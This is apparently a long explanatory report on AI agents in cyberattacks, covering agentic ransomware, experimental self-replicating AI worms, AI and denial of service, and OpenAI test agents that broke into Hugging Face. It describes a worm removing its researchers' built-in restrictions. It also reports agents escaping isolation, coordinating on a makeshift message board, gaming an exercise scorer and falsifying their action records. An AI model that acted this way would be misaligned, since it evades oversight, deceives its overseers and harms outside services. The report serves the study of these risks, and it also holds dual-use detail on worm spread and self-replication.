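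The attack seems to have failed, and Clark reports no encrypted files. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE and then found that the file was not there. Over the next five and a half minutes, it wrote a series of scripts to get out of the container, the closed-off environment where Langflow was running, and encrypt files on the host machine. Clark presents this as a harder version of the 31-second correction. But the final script was meant to copy ENCFORGE from the folder where the download had failed, so it probably had nothing to copy. Sysdig's researchers later found the program on the attacker's server under a slightly different name, which may be why the agent could not download it.

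The agent's persistence was therefore less useful than it looks. It quickly solved a difficult technical problem but apparently overlooked a simple one, much as the DeepSeek agent chose a popular program without first considering whether the exploit would work. The improvement in the encryption is clearer, but Sysdig has not established whether an AI wrote ENCFORGE or the operator wrote or bought it. A usable program appeared within weeks, so the lost key was a poor reason for reassurance.

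### Whether such attacks change defence or only its speed

Clark concluded from the first attack that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent, and that attackers can try every old vulnerability at almost no cost. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, security consultant John Bambenek instead emphasized that the flaw was already known, and said AI was only exposing how much technology had always been open to attack. Criminals did not need AI for simple database extortion. Clark mentions earlier campaigns against MySQL databases that reused one contact address across thousands of victims.

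Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told TechTarget that AI does not fundamentally change how attackers behave but greatly affects their speed and scale. Like Google, he considers such attacks noisy but fast, so defenders who notice one have to act at once. According to ITPro, Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, went further and said defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage.

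The agent corrected one login in 31 seconds, but Sysdig's evidence indicates that the whole attack took minutes or longer. The agent spent about eight minutes on a single check of the database server, after searching another server. A defender who noticed the first break-in therefore had at least several minutes to respond. That may be enough for a security team on duty to disconnect a server, but not for a firm like Fennick, where nobody is watching at night.

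The two sides recommend much the same measures. Sysdig advises updating Langflow, changing default keys and passwords, keeping administrator accounts off the internet and limiting which outside addresses a server can contact. These were sensible precautions before language models existed. The last would have blocked the agent's route through the Langflow server, but the database server was also exposed to the internet, so the agent could have attacked it from another machine.

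The lost key matters more for what defenders should change, because some companies plan to pay the ransom as a last resort if their backups fail. That was always risky, and it becomes riskier if careless operators leave encryption to agents that may not keep the key. Clark recommends that companies keep copies of their AI models offline or in a form that nobody can alter, and the same applies to ordinary databases. Fennick's only backup is on a server in its office network, where an agent that found the right password could encrypt or delete it along with everything else.

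## Experiments with AI worms that adapt to each machine

A computer worm is a program that spreads by installing copies of itself on other machines, and each copy then looks for more machines to infect. Nothing suggests that JadePuffer's agent copied itself onto the servers it attacked.

In 2017 WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. According to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, it got in through EternalBlue, a flaw in the file-sharing software of older versions of Windows. A patch had been available for months, and WannaCry could not use the flaw to infect patched computers or devise another way in. An AI agent might find one, which is why researchers have begun to build experimental worms around language models.

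### How much one patch slows a worm

A worm grows if each infected machine infects more than one other on average. This average is the number of machines each one tries to infect multiplied by the share of tries that succeed. If each infected machine tries 50 others and 4% of the tries succeed, it infects two. Those two infect four more, and after ten rounds 2,047 machines have been infected, including the first.

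If the worm relies on one flaw, patching every vulnerable machine reduces its success rate to zero. Patching slightly more than half of them can be enough to end the outbreak, because the success rate drops below 2% and each infected machine then infects fewer than one other on average.

An adaptive worm loses only the successes that depended on that flaw. If those were a quarter of its successes, its success rate falls from 4% to 3%, and each infected machine still infects an average of 1.5 others.

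| Defence | Machines tried | Success rate | New infections per machine | Total infected after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4% | 2 | 2,047 |
| One flaw closed, worm relies on it | 50 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| One flaw closed, adaptive worm | 50 | 3% | 1.5 | 171 |
| Network divided, no flaw closed | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | About 5 |
| Network divided and one flaw closed, adaptive worm | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 2 or 3 |

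These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the spread in later rounds because a worm eventually runs out of new machines. The result also depends on how many different ways the worm can find to break in. If a single flaw accounted for more than half of its successes, patching that flaw would stop the adaptive worm too. Dividing the network works against both kinds of worm because it limits how many machines each copy can reach, whatever flaws those machines have.

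Some weaknesses that an AI worm can exploit have no patch. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* gives weak passwords and careless configuration as examples. Fennick could install the March fix for its web shop and still lose the order database to a worm that found the old reporting tool's password.

### The Toronto experiment

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether an agent could control such a worm. They released it into an isolated network of 33 Linux and Windows virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers did not train further. The model fits on one data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven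 worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the researchers withheld the model's name and details of how the worm works.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human involvement. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies. The researchers checked the machines directly because the worm could alter its own code, which made its logs unreliable. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes used this ability to remove restrictions they had built in.

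The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, a figure TechTarget repeats, but this appears to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3). Their figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines.

Individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable technique but carried it out incorrectly, for example by making a syntax error. Several copies of the worm could attack the same machine, and these repeated attempts made up for some failures. They did not overcome every obstacle, as Fang and colleagues had also found with GPT-4, and in an average run about ten of the 33 machines were still uncompromised at the end of the week.

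Several conditions favoured the worm. The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no antivirus software or active firewall. Every machine could reach every other. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself, because the model made too many errors when it tried to do this without them.

In the main runs, the worm also didn't have to set up its model on victims' hardware. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so they served the model to all the copies from a shared pool. They acknowledge that the worm may therefore have spread faster than it would in a real outbreak. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed and started its own model in 69% of 32 attempts.

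They also limited the worm by choosing a fairly small model and giving it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a preprint on hidden compromises of AI agents, treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. This reading is fair because the worm found different ways into different machines but never had to avoid a defender.

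The researchers also tested the worm on three flaws disclosed in 2026, after the model's training data ended. It gained full control of the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The network was isolated, so the researchers supplied information about the flaws, including published instructions for exploiting two of them. The worm still had to make those instructions work, much as GPT-4 did when Fang and colleagues gave it descriptions of n-days. The test was less demanding than what Goldman (2026) describes in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, where the worm reads new security advisories online and works out how to exploit the flaws.

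### Models that copy themselves

A worm that depends on its operator's servers stops when somebody shuts them down. To keep running, it must copy its model to the machines it infects. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this ability at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server through a flawed website, find login credentials, copy a model and its scaffolding to the server, and get the new copy to answer questions.

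Open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure only the skills that self-replication requires.

| Model | Model it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
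|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
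| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline rates. This makes sense for measuring skill, and an attacker could get round many of the refusals by rewording the request. But their claim that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 is too strong. Qwen3.6-27B had to copy only itself, while GPT-5.4 had to copy a much larger model, with about 119 GB of weights. The two also used different scaffolding.

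On these easy targets, moving and starting the model was harder than breaking in, and most of Claude's improvement came at that later stage. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and produced 29 copies.

In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw and started a new copy there. The three steps together took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This proves that such a chain is possible, but one success is little evidence of how often it would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the first test, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps.

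The test was easier than Toronto's in one respect, because the researchers told each agent which machine to attack. Each website had a single simple flaw and gave access to the server's login credentials, which real websites seldom do. The servers had suitable GPUs and no defences. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle.

### AISI's tests of separate skills

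AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period. It draws on RepliBench, which tests separate self-replication skills, such as obtaining a model's weights, buying computing power and keeping access to it. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

As in the long attacks on AISI's ranges, the overall chance of failure grows with each stage, so a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

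This caution applies to models released up to October 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was much better at installing a model on a new machine, which had been one of the weak stages. A worm would still need to go unnoticed, which Palisade's experiment did not test because its servers had no defences either. However, a worm can skip some of AISI's tasks, because it doesn't need to pass a bank's identity check or rent a server if it can steal one.

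AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stresses that a human launches the worm. Air and colleagues are more worried that an agent might one day copy itself on its own initiative. They note that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on self-replication tests, and that Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards.

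### Why a provider cannot switch off such a worm

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts once it discovered the group, but a worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' computers needs no account and sends no data to the model's developer. The developer could stop offering the model for download, but existing copies would still work, including any whose safety training an attacker had removed.

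In Guan and colleagues' design, each infected machine with a suitable GPU can run its own copy of the model. Weaker devices send their prompts to one of these machines. If defenders disconnect that machine, the devices can switch to another that the worm has already set up. Shutting down the attacker's first computer would not stop the worm, and the attacker might not be able to stop it either.

The machines' owners can still disconnect infected computers, change stolen passwords and block traffic between parts of a network. They can also concentrate on the machines with GPUs, which only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network were meant to have. If the owners cleaned all five and blocked connections to outside models, the worm's copies on other machines would have no model to direct them. One company could coordinate this, but it would be much harder across thousands of small firms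 and households, many of which would not know they were infected.

Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost of each new infection at zero, because the victims supply the computing power and electricity. That was already roughly true of WannaCry, but an adaptive worm could also tailor its attacks, as Zhuo and colleagues expect agents in general to do. Even an old laptop might then be worth infecting as a route to something more valuable.

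### Heavy models and conspicuous traffic

Adapting to each machine makes a worm slower. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because it needed hundreds of responses from its model for each target. Five days would give a company with competent monitoring considerable time to respond. Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy, but they had simpler targets and did not have to search for them.

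Copying a large model is also hard to hide. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told Goldman that the file transfers and unusual activity would give defenders a chance to spot such a worm, though this advantage will shrink as models get smaller. Sending 119 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours. At Fennick, which has little reason to move that much data, the transfer would stand out to anyone who looked, but it might pass for normal business at a company that works with AI models. Air and colleagues found that their agents moved the files in several ways, and some downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead, so a rule that detects only one method would miss the others.

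A smaller model would be easier to move and could run on more devices, but it might not be capable enough to spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic tested this trade-off in October 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of more than a terabyte, copied a much smaller model to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. The devices had deliberately open connections, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. None of the other open-weight models completed the process without GLM-5.2's help.

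Anthropic also ran a mid-sized model across 15 cheap television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, breaking into one device would take about three days if it required 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's researchers expect models to shrink and household devices to become more powerful, and think such worms may be only months away. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that their estimates of the worm's spread were rough because they were based on one type of device and one past botnet. It also quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, cautioning that nobody had independently verified the work.

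Neither the Toronto nor the Palisade experiment had defenders trying to stop the attack. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that inconsistent configurations, old systems and security software make real networks harder to spread through than a laboratory. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before they release a complete worm. Inconsistent configurations are a weaker obstacle than he suggests, because an adaptive worm is designed to handle them. Monitoring and divided networks should hinder such a worm more, but many small firms and most households have neither.

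## Denial of service, and what AI agents have been shown to do

People who spread worms through household devices often do so to launch denial-of-service attacks. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through home routers and cameras. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that it infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak that November. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, its operators attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and in the process hit Dyn, one of the companies that translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter. Mirai contained no AI, so anyone who thinks AI agents have changed this kind of attack has to explain what they add.

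### Three ways to overload a service

A denial-of-service attack works when demand on some part of a system exceeds that part's capacity. The attacker can overload the internet connection, the equipment that directs traffic, or the application itself. Specialists measure the first kind of attack in bits per second, the second in packets per second, and the third in requests per second.

Suppose Fennick's web shop has a connection of one gigabit (1,000 megabits) per second. Ten hijacked devices can fill it by each sending 100 megabits per second, and the network then drops customers' traffic along with the attacker's. An attacker can also use a technique called reflection and amplification, which involves sending short queries to public servers with Fennick's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send their much longer answers to Fennick.

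Data crosses the internet in packets, and a router or firewall has to process each one, however small. A full one-gigabit connection carries about 81,000 standard full-size packets per second, but nearly 1.5 million of the smallest. A firewall that can inspect 500,000 packets per second could therefore handle a connection full of large packets but would fail on one full of the smallest.

Attacks on the application need much less traffic. Suppose a search of Fennick's catalogue occupies one of the server's eight processors for half a second. The server can then complete 16 searches per second. If an attacker requests 20 per second, the queue grows by four every second. After ten minutes, 2,400 searches are waiting, and a customer's new search takes two and a half minutes to start. The attacker's requests would use less than a thousandth of the connection's capacity.

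None of these methods relies on a flaw in the shop's software, so the March fix would not stop them. A faster server would help against the searches, but somebody has to filter a large flood before it reaches Fennick's connection. Cloudflare, NETSCOUT, Qrator Labs and StormWall sell this kind of protection. Most public figures on denial of service come from such companies, which gain customers when the threat looks serious.

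### Aisuru and the arithmetic of a record attack

A botnet of 300,000 devices that each send 100 megabits per second produces 30 terabits per second, enough to fill 30,000 connections like Fennick's. This is close to the record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, which Cloudflare measured in November 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this attack came from a botnet called Aisuru, or Kimwolf, and lasted 35 seconds.

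The assumed 100 megabits per device is a little high. *DDoS-for-Hire and the Evolving Use of AI*, Conrad's article for NETSCOUT, describes a smaller botnet called RapperBot, which had 65,000 to 95,000 devices and a capacity of two to six terabits per second, or between 21 and 92 megabits per device. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru had infected one to four million machines, so it would have needed only 8 to 31 megabits from each to set the record. Most of them were Android TV devices, according to CyberInsider.

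An AI agent would have had little to do in such an attack, because the operator gives one command and every device sends as much traffic as it can. JadePuffer's agent took 31 seconds to correct a single failed login, almost as long as the entire record attack.

The largest attacks have also come to depend less on botnets. Cloudflare counted 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. The number rose by 519%, from about 130 in the first quarter to about 805 in the second. Over the same six months, attackers shifted their emphasis from botnet floods to reflection and amplification, so the increase is poor evidence that AI is helping criminals build botnets.

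### Where an agent could help

An agent could contribute to denial of service in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Role | What an agent might do | Best public evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting machines | Break into cameras and routers and add them to a botnet | A criminal's claim to have improved a scanner with a chatbot; laboratory tests of AI worms | Moderate for help from AI; none for a real botnet built by an agent |
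| Choosing the target and method | Find the slowest page of Fennick's shop and attack it at the busiest hour | A protection company's description of unnamed services | Weak |
| Adapting to defences | Notice that Fennick has blocked the traffic and change it | General claims without a named attack | Very weak |
| Overloading a service by its own requests | Request pages faster than the shop can serve them | Measurements by the owners of affected websites | Strong for AI companies' crawlers, most of which are not agents |

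The best documented example of recruitment is a forum post from January 2025. Conrad reports that a user called KuroCracks offered a free program that scans for devices with a known flaw and exploits them. The post advertised it as "great for botnets" and said that ChatGPT had helped optimise it. If this is true, a person used a chatbot to improve an ordinary scanner, and no agent was choosing which devices to attack. The agent whose instructions Symantec captured in 2026 had tools for managing botnets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), but they never ran on the decoy server.

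Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but that people had to adapt it by hand to each new type of processor. An AI agent could do that work, much as the experimental worms adapted their attacks to different machines. Bailey expects this to change the economics of botnets but not to produce new kinds of attack. He does not think Anthropic's October tests demonstrated the change convincingly, because the network was simulated and the break-in was trivial.

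### Qrator's botnet of 5.76 million devices

The largest botnet Qrator recorded in 2024 had about 227,000 devices, and the largest in 2025 had 5.76 million. In ITPro's *Cyber experts have been warning about AI-powered DDoS attacks* (2025), Andrey Leskin, the company's chief technology officer, claims that attackers "using AI tools" caused this roughly 25-fold increase.

The 25-fold increase compares a very large botnet with an unrelated, smaller one from the previous year. Qrator Labs (2025) first recorded the larger botnet in March 2025, when it already had 1.33 million addresses, and saw 4.6 million in May and 5.76 million on 1 September. Its roughly fourfold growth over that period accounts for only part of the increase.

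Qrator also counted blocked internet addresses and treated them as devices. This count can be too low, because several devices in a home often share one address, or too high, because a device may receive a new address when it reconnects. The September attack came in two waves an hour apart, of 2.8 million and about 3 million devices, according to Hackread's *Qrator Labs Mitigated Record L7 DDoS Attack from 5.76M-Device Botnet*. The total of 5.76 million is almost the sum of the two, so few addresses can have appeared in both. The operator may have held half the botnet back for the second wave, or some devices may have returned with new addresses. Either way, the number of devices active at one time may have been closer to three million.

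That is still an enormous botnet, but its size does not show how the operator built it. Mirai grew about ninefold between its first day and its peak in 2016, without a language model. In its own research, Qrator gives another explanation, that developing countries have connected many poorly secured devices. Leskin replies that vulnerable devices were plentiful before 2025 and that only the speed of capturing them has changed. But neither ITPro nor Cyprus Mail's *AI turns botnets into powerful tools against Cypriot firms* (2025), which carries the same claim, mentions any AI tool recovered from the attackers.

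Qrator's figures alone are evidence of a large botnet, but not that AI played a part in it. Investigators could test that claim by obtaining the software that recruited the devices and finding out whether a language model wrote or directed it, and whether infections accelerated after the operator began using the model.

### Attacks for hire through a chat window

Criminals have long sold denial-of-service attacks through websites called booters, whose customers need no technical skill. NETSCOUT says some of these services now have conversational interfaces. Darren Anstee, its chief technology officer for security, told the business site Verdict that a customer can ask for an attack on an organisation during its business hours. The tool then studies the target, chooses the most suitable attacks and launches them.

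Such a tool would do nearly everything except choose the victim. But Anstee names no service that offers it and no organisation that suffered such an attack. Conrad's article does name AI models sold to criminals, including a version of WormGPT at $50 a month and Xanthorox at $300. Those products mainly write code or answer questions rather than run attacks. Conrad also acknowledges that another security company, Trend Micro, found some of Xanthorox's advertised features missing.

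A chat window adds little for a customer who could already type Fennick's address into a booter's web form. The tool's survey of the target could matter more, because even if a flood fails against Fennick's connection, the tool might discover that 20 catalogue searches per second will stall the server. Police regularly seize booters, and they took nine booter domains in May 2025. The records of a seized service could show whether it had chosen an attack based on such a survey.

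Conrad argues that the wider statistics fit a growing number of attackers. NETSCOUT observed more than eight million attacks in the first half of 2025, and the security company KELA found that mentions of malicious AI tools on criminal forums had risen 219%. Criminals may talk about a tool much more than they use it, though. Conrad also concedes that no single figure can be attributed only to AI.

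There is even less evidence for claims about adaptation. Conrad writes that AI-enhanced attacks now analyse a target's defences in real time, but does not name any such attack. He cites a report by Imperva in which simple bot attacks on the travel sector rose from 34% to 52%. This may mean that more people can launch attacks, but an increase in simple bots is hardly evidence that attacks have become more adaptive.

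Ordinary programs can also get around some defences. At a conference in 2026, NETSCOUT's Nuno Ceitil described "carpet bombing", in which an attacker spreads traffic over many machines on the same network. In his example, reported by ITWeb, the attacker divides 100 gigabits per second among 1,000 machines. Each machine receives only 100 megabits per second, too little to set off most alarms, but the network still receives the full amount.

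An agent would be more useful in a long attack on an application, where it could watch which requests Fennick blocked and try others. According to ITPro, a bot attack on an online retailer in September 2025 lasted 14 hours and 33 minutes. That would have given an agent ample time to adapt, but there is no indication that one did.

### Bots that pose as AI crawlers, and real crawlers

AI companies use crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages, to collect training data and to answer users' questions. Attackers have begun to imitate these crawlers. According to iXBT's *ChatGPT ни при чем* (2026), StormWall recorded floods of requests in Russia in September and October 2026 that were labelled as coming from GPTBot or ChatGPT-User, two of OpenAI's programs. News sites received 32% of these attacks, online shops 26%, banks 17% and telecommunications companies 14%.

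The attackers mostly chose websites that admitted AI crawlers, presumably because those sites were less likely to block the traffic. The disguise requires no AI, because a bot identifies itself with a line of text that its operator can set to anything. StormWall noticed that the impostors also requested parts of websites that real AI crawlers seldom visit. A simpler check for website owners is to compare a visitor's address with the list OpenAI publishes for its crawlers. StormWall forecast that impostors could account for 5% to 10% of all bot traffic in Russia by the end of 2026. Its report does not include attack sizes, so it is unclear how much damage the disguise has done.

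Real crawlers can overload a website without anyone intending it. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler had taken the web shop of Triplegangers offline. Triplegangers is a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of human models. Its shop had more than 65,000 products, each with its own page and at least three photographs, so a complete copy required at least 260,000 requests. The crawler sent them from about 600 IP addresses. OpenAI says its crawler respects a file that site owners can use to refuse access, but Triplegangers had not configured one correctly.

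Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported a similar problem in July 2024. One AI crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in May, almost 10 of them in a single day, because a bug made it fetch the same files repeatedly. That day's traffic averaged about 0.9 gigabits per second, nearly enough to fill Fennick's connection. Read the Docs had enough capacity to avoid an outage, but the crawler left it with a bill of more than $5,000.

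These cases are the best evidence that AI companies' software can deny service, but they are weak evidence about agents. An ordinary crawler follows links by fixed rules, without a language model deciding what to do next. An agent with a browser could cause the same problem if its operator told it to compare every product in Fennick's shop and set no limit on its speed. A thousand copies of the agent would make this much more likely. However, not every large agent incident causes a denial of service. OpenAI says its agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not affect the service's availability, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

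### Why no agent is known to have run a whole attack

No public account appears to document a denial-of-service attack that an AI agent planned and ran from start to finish, although agents have stolen data and damaged databases. The most likely reason is that attackers have little need for an agent. *Record-Breaking DDoS Attacks Mark 2025 Q3 as Aisuru Botnet Emerges*, a summary of Cloudflare's findings, reports that parts of the Aisuru botnet could be rented for hundreds to thousands of dollars. The work was already automated, and customers did not have to build anything.

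An agent's ability to adapt also matters less in a flood than in a break-in, because the attacker meets fewer unexpected obstacles and can usually rent more devices if the flood is too small.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, said that a traditional botnet costs little to operate, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). An attacker gains little by paying for these if a fixed program would do the job.

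Such attacks may also have happened unnoticed. Fennick's technician would see the same packets whether a person or an agent chose the target. To identify an agent, investigators would need the attacker's control server, its logs or records from the company that supplied the model. An outage alone is even weaker evidence of an agent's involvement. After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, IBTimes UK found that officials and the companies had reported no evidence of malicious AI.

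### Amodei's botnet forecast

The most dramatic claim about AI and botnets concerns the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote of his "worry" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He published the essay on 12 September, so that period ends between March and September 2027.

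Amodei starts from OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. He supposes a swarm that is more capable but similarly misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and he assumes that AI progress is accelerating. Misalignment is not necessary for such an attack, since a criminal could order an obedient swarm to carry it out. Amodei predicts only that a swarm will be capable of a takeover by September 2027, so he could still maintain that he was right if none had happened by then.

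Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet consists of many networks with different equipment and no central switch. This diversity protects less well against an adaptive worm like Toronto's, although that worm was slow even on a small network.

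John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that the agents would also need a lot of computing power, which depends on scarce chips. Anthropic tried to answer this objection with its October tests on television boxes. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the company found models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the steps of replication but not reliably complete them all. Anthropic said that if such models kept improving at their past rate, they could reliably complete every step by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

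In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper, but with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the probability was not zero but that nobody yet knew what it was.

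The shortage of computing power would limit a swarm of agents more than a botnet built by a single agent, because a hijacked camera can send traffic without running a language model. Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would probably install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. A few machines could then run the model and break into new devices, while millions of others ran ordinary attack software. Cutting off the model would slow the botnet's growth, but the devices already captured could still flood a target if their operator kept a way to command them.

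An attacker can do great damage without disrupting the entire internet. The attack on Dyn disrupted many large websites through one supplier. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that in 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

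Most of the remedies Anthropic proposes are old. Internet providers could warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict their access until they fix the problem, which worked well against Mirai. The UK has also banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Both measures reduce the number of machines available to a botnet, whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent is recruiting them.

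## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

Amodei based his forecast on an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for training and testing them. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents were supposed to be doing security exercises in isolation. OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

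Hugging Face has published its own accounts. A third is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

### Exercises that had no solution

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each exercise, an agent receives a program with a specified vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full capabilities.

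Some of the exercises are impossible, because the specified vulnerability gives no access to the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%. According to OpenAI, no model has answered 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) correctly. But 30% of 898 is about 269, so either the creators' estimate is too high or models have obtained at least 71 flags in unintended ways. The second is quite possible, because the agents in July found a way to calculate flags without exploiting anything.

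OpenAI's description of the models changed. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model. "Pre-release" suggested that OpenAI planned to release the second model. OpenAI later called it an internal research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

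Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other 5%. Those shares alone do not show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because they do not account for how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

### How the attack grew

On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some got out of their isolated environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They also turned that service into a message board, where agents with separate exercises could exchange findings. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for help on what became the main board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

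The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so an agent could have cheated and got full marks by submitting a calculated flag, without attacking Hugging Face.

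Hundreds of agents then divided up the work of fooling a check that did not exist. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercises but produce information for the rest. Some agents learned to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 records and found falsifications in at least 96. All the falsifications they noticed were small tests.

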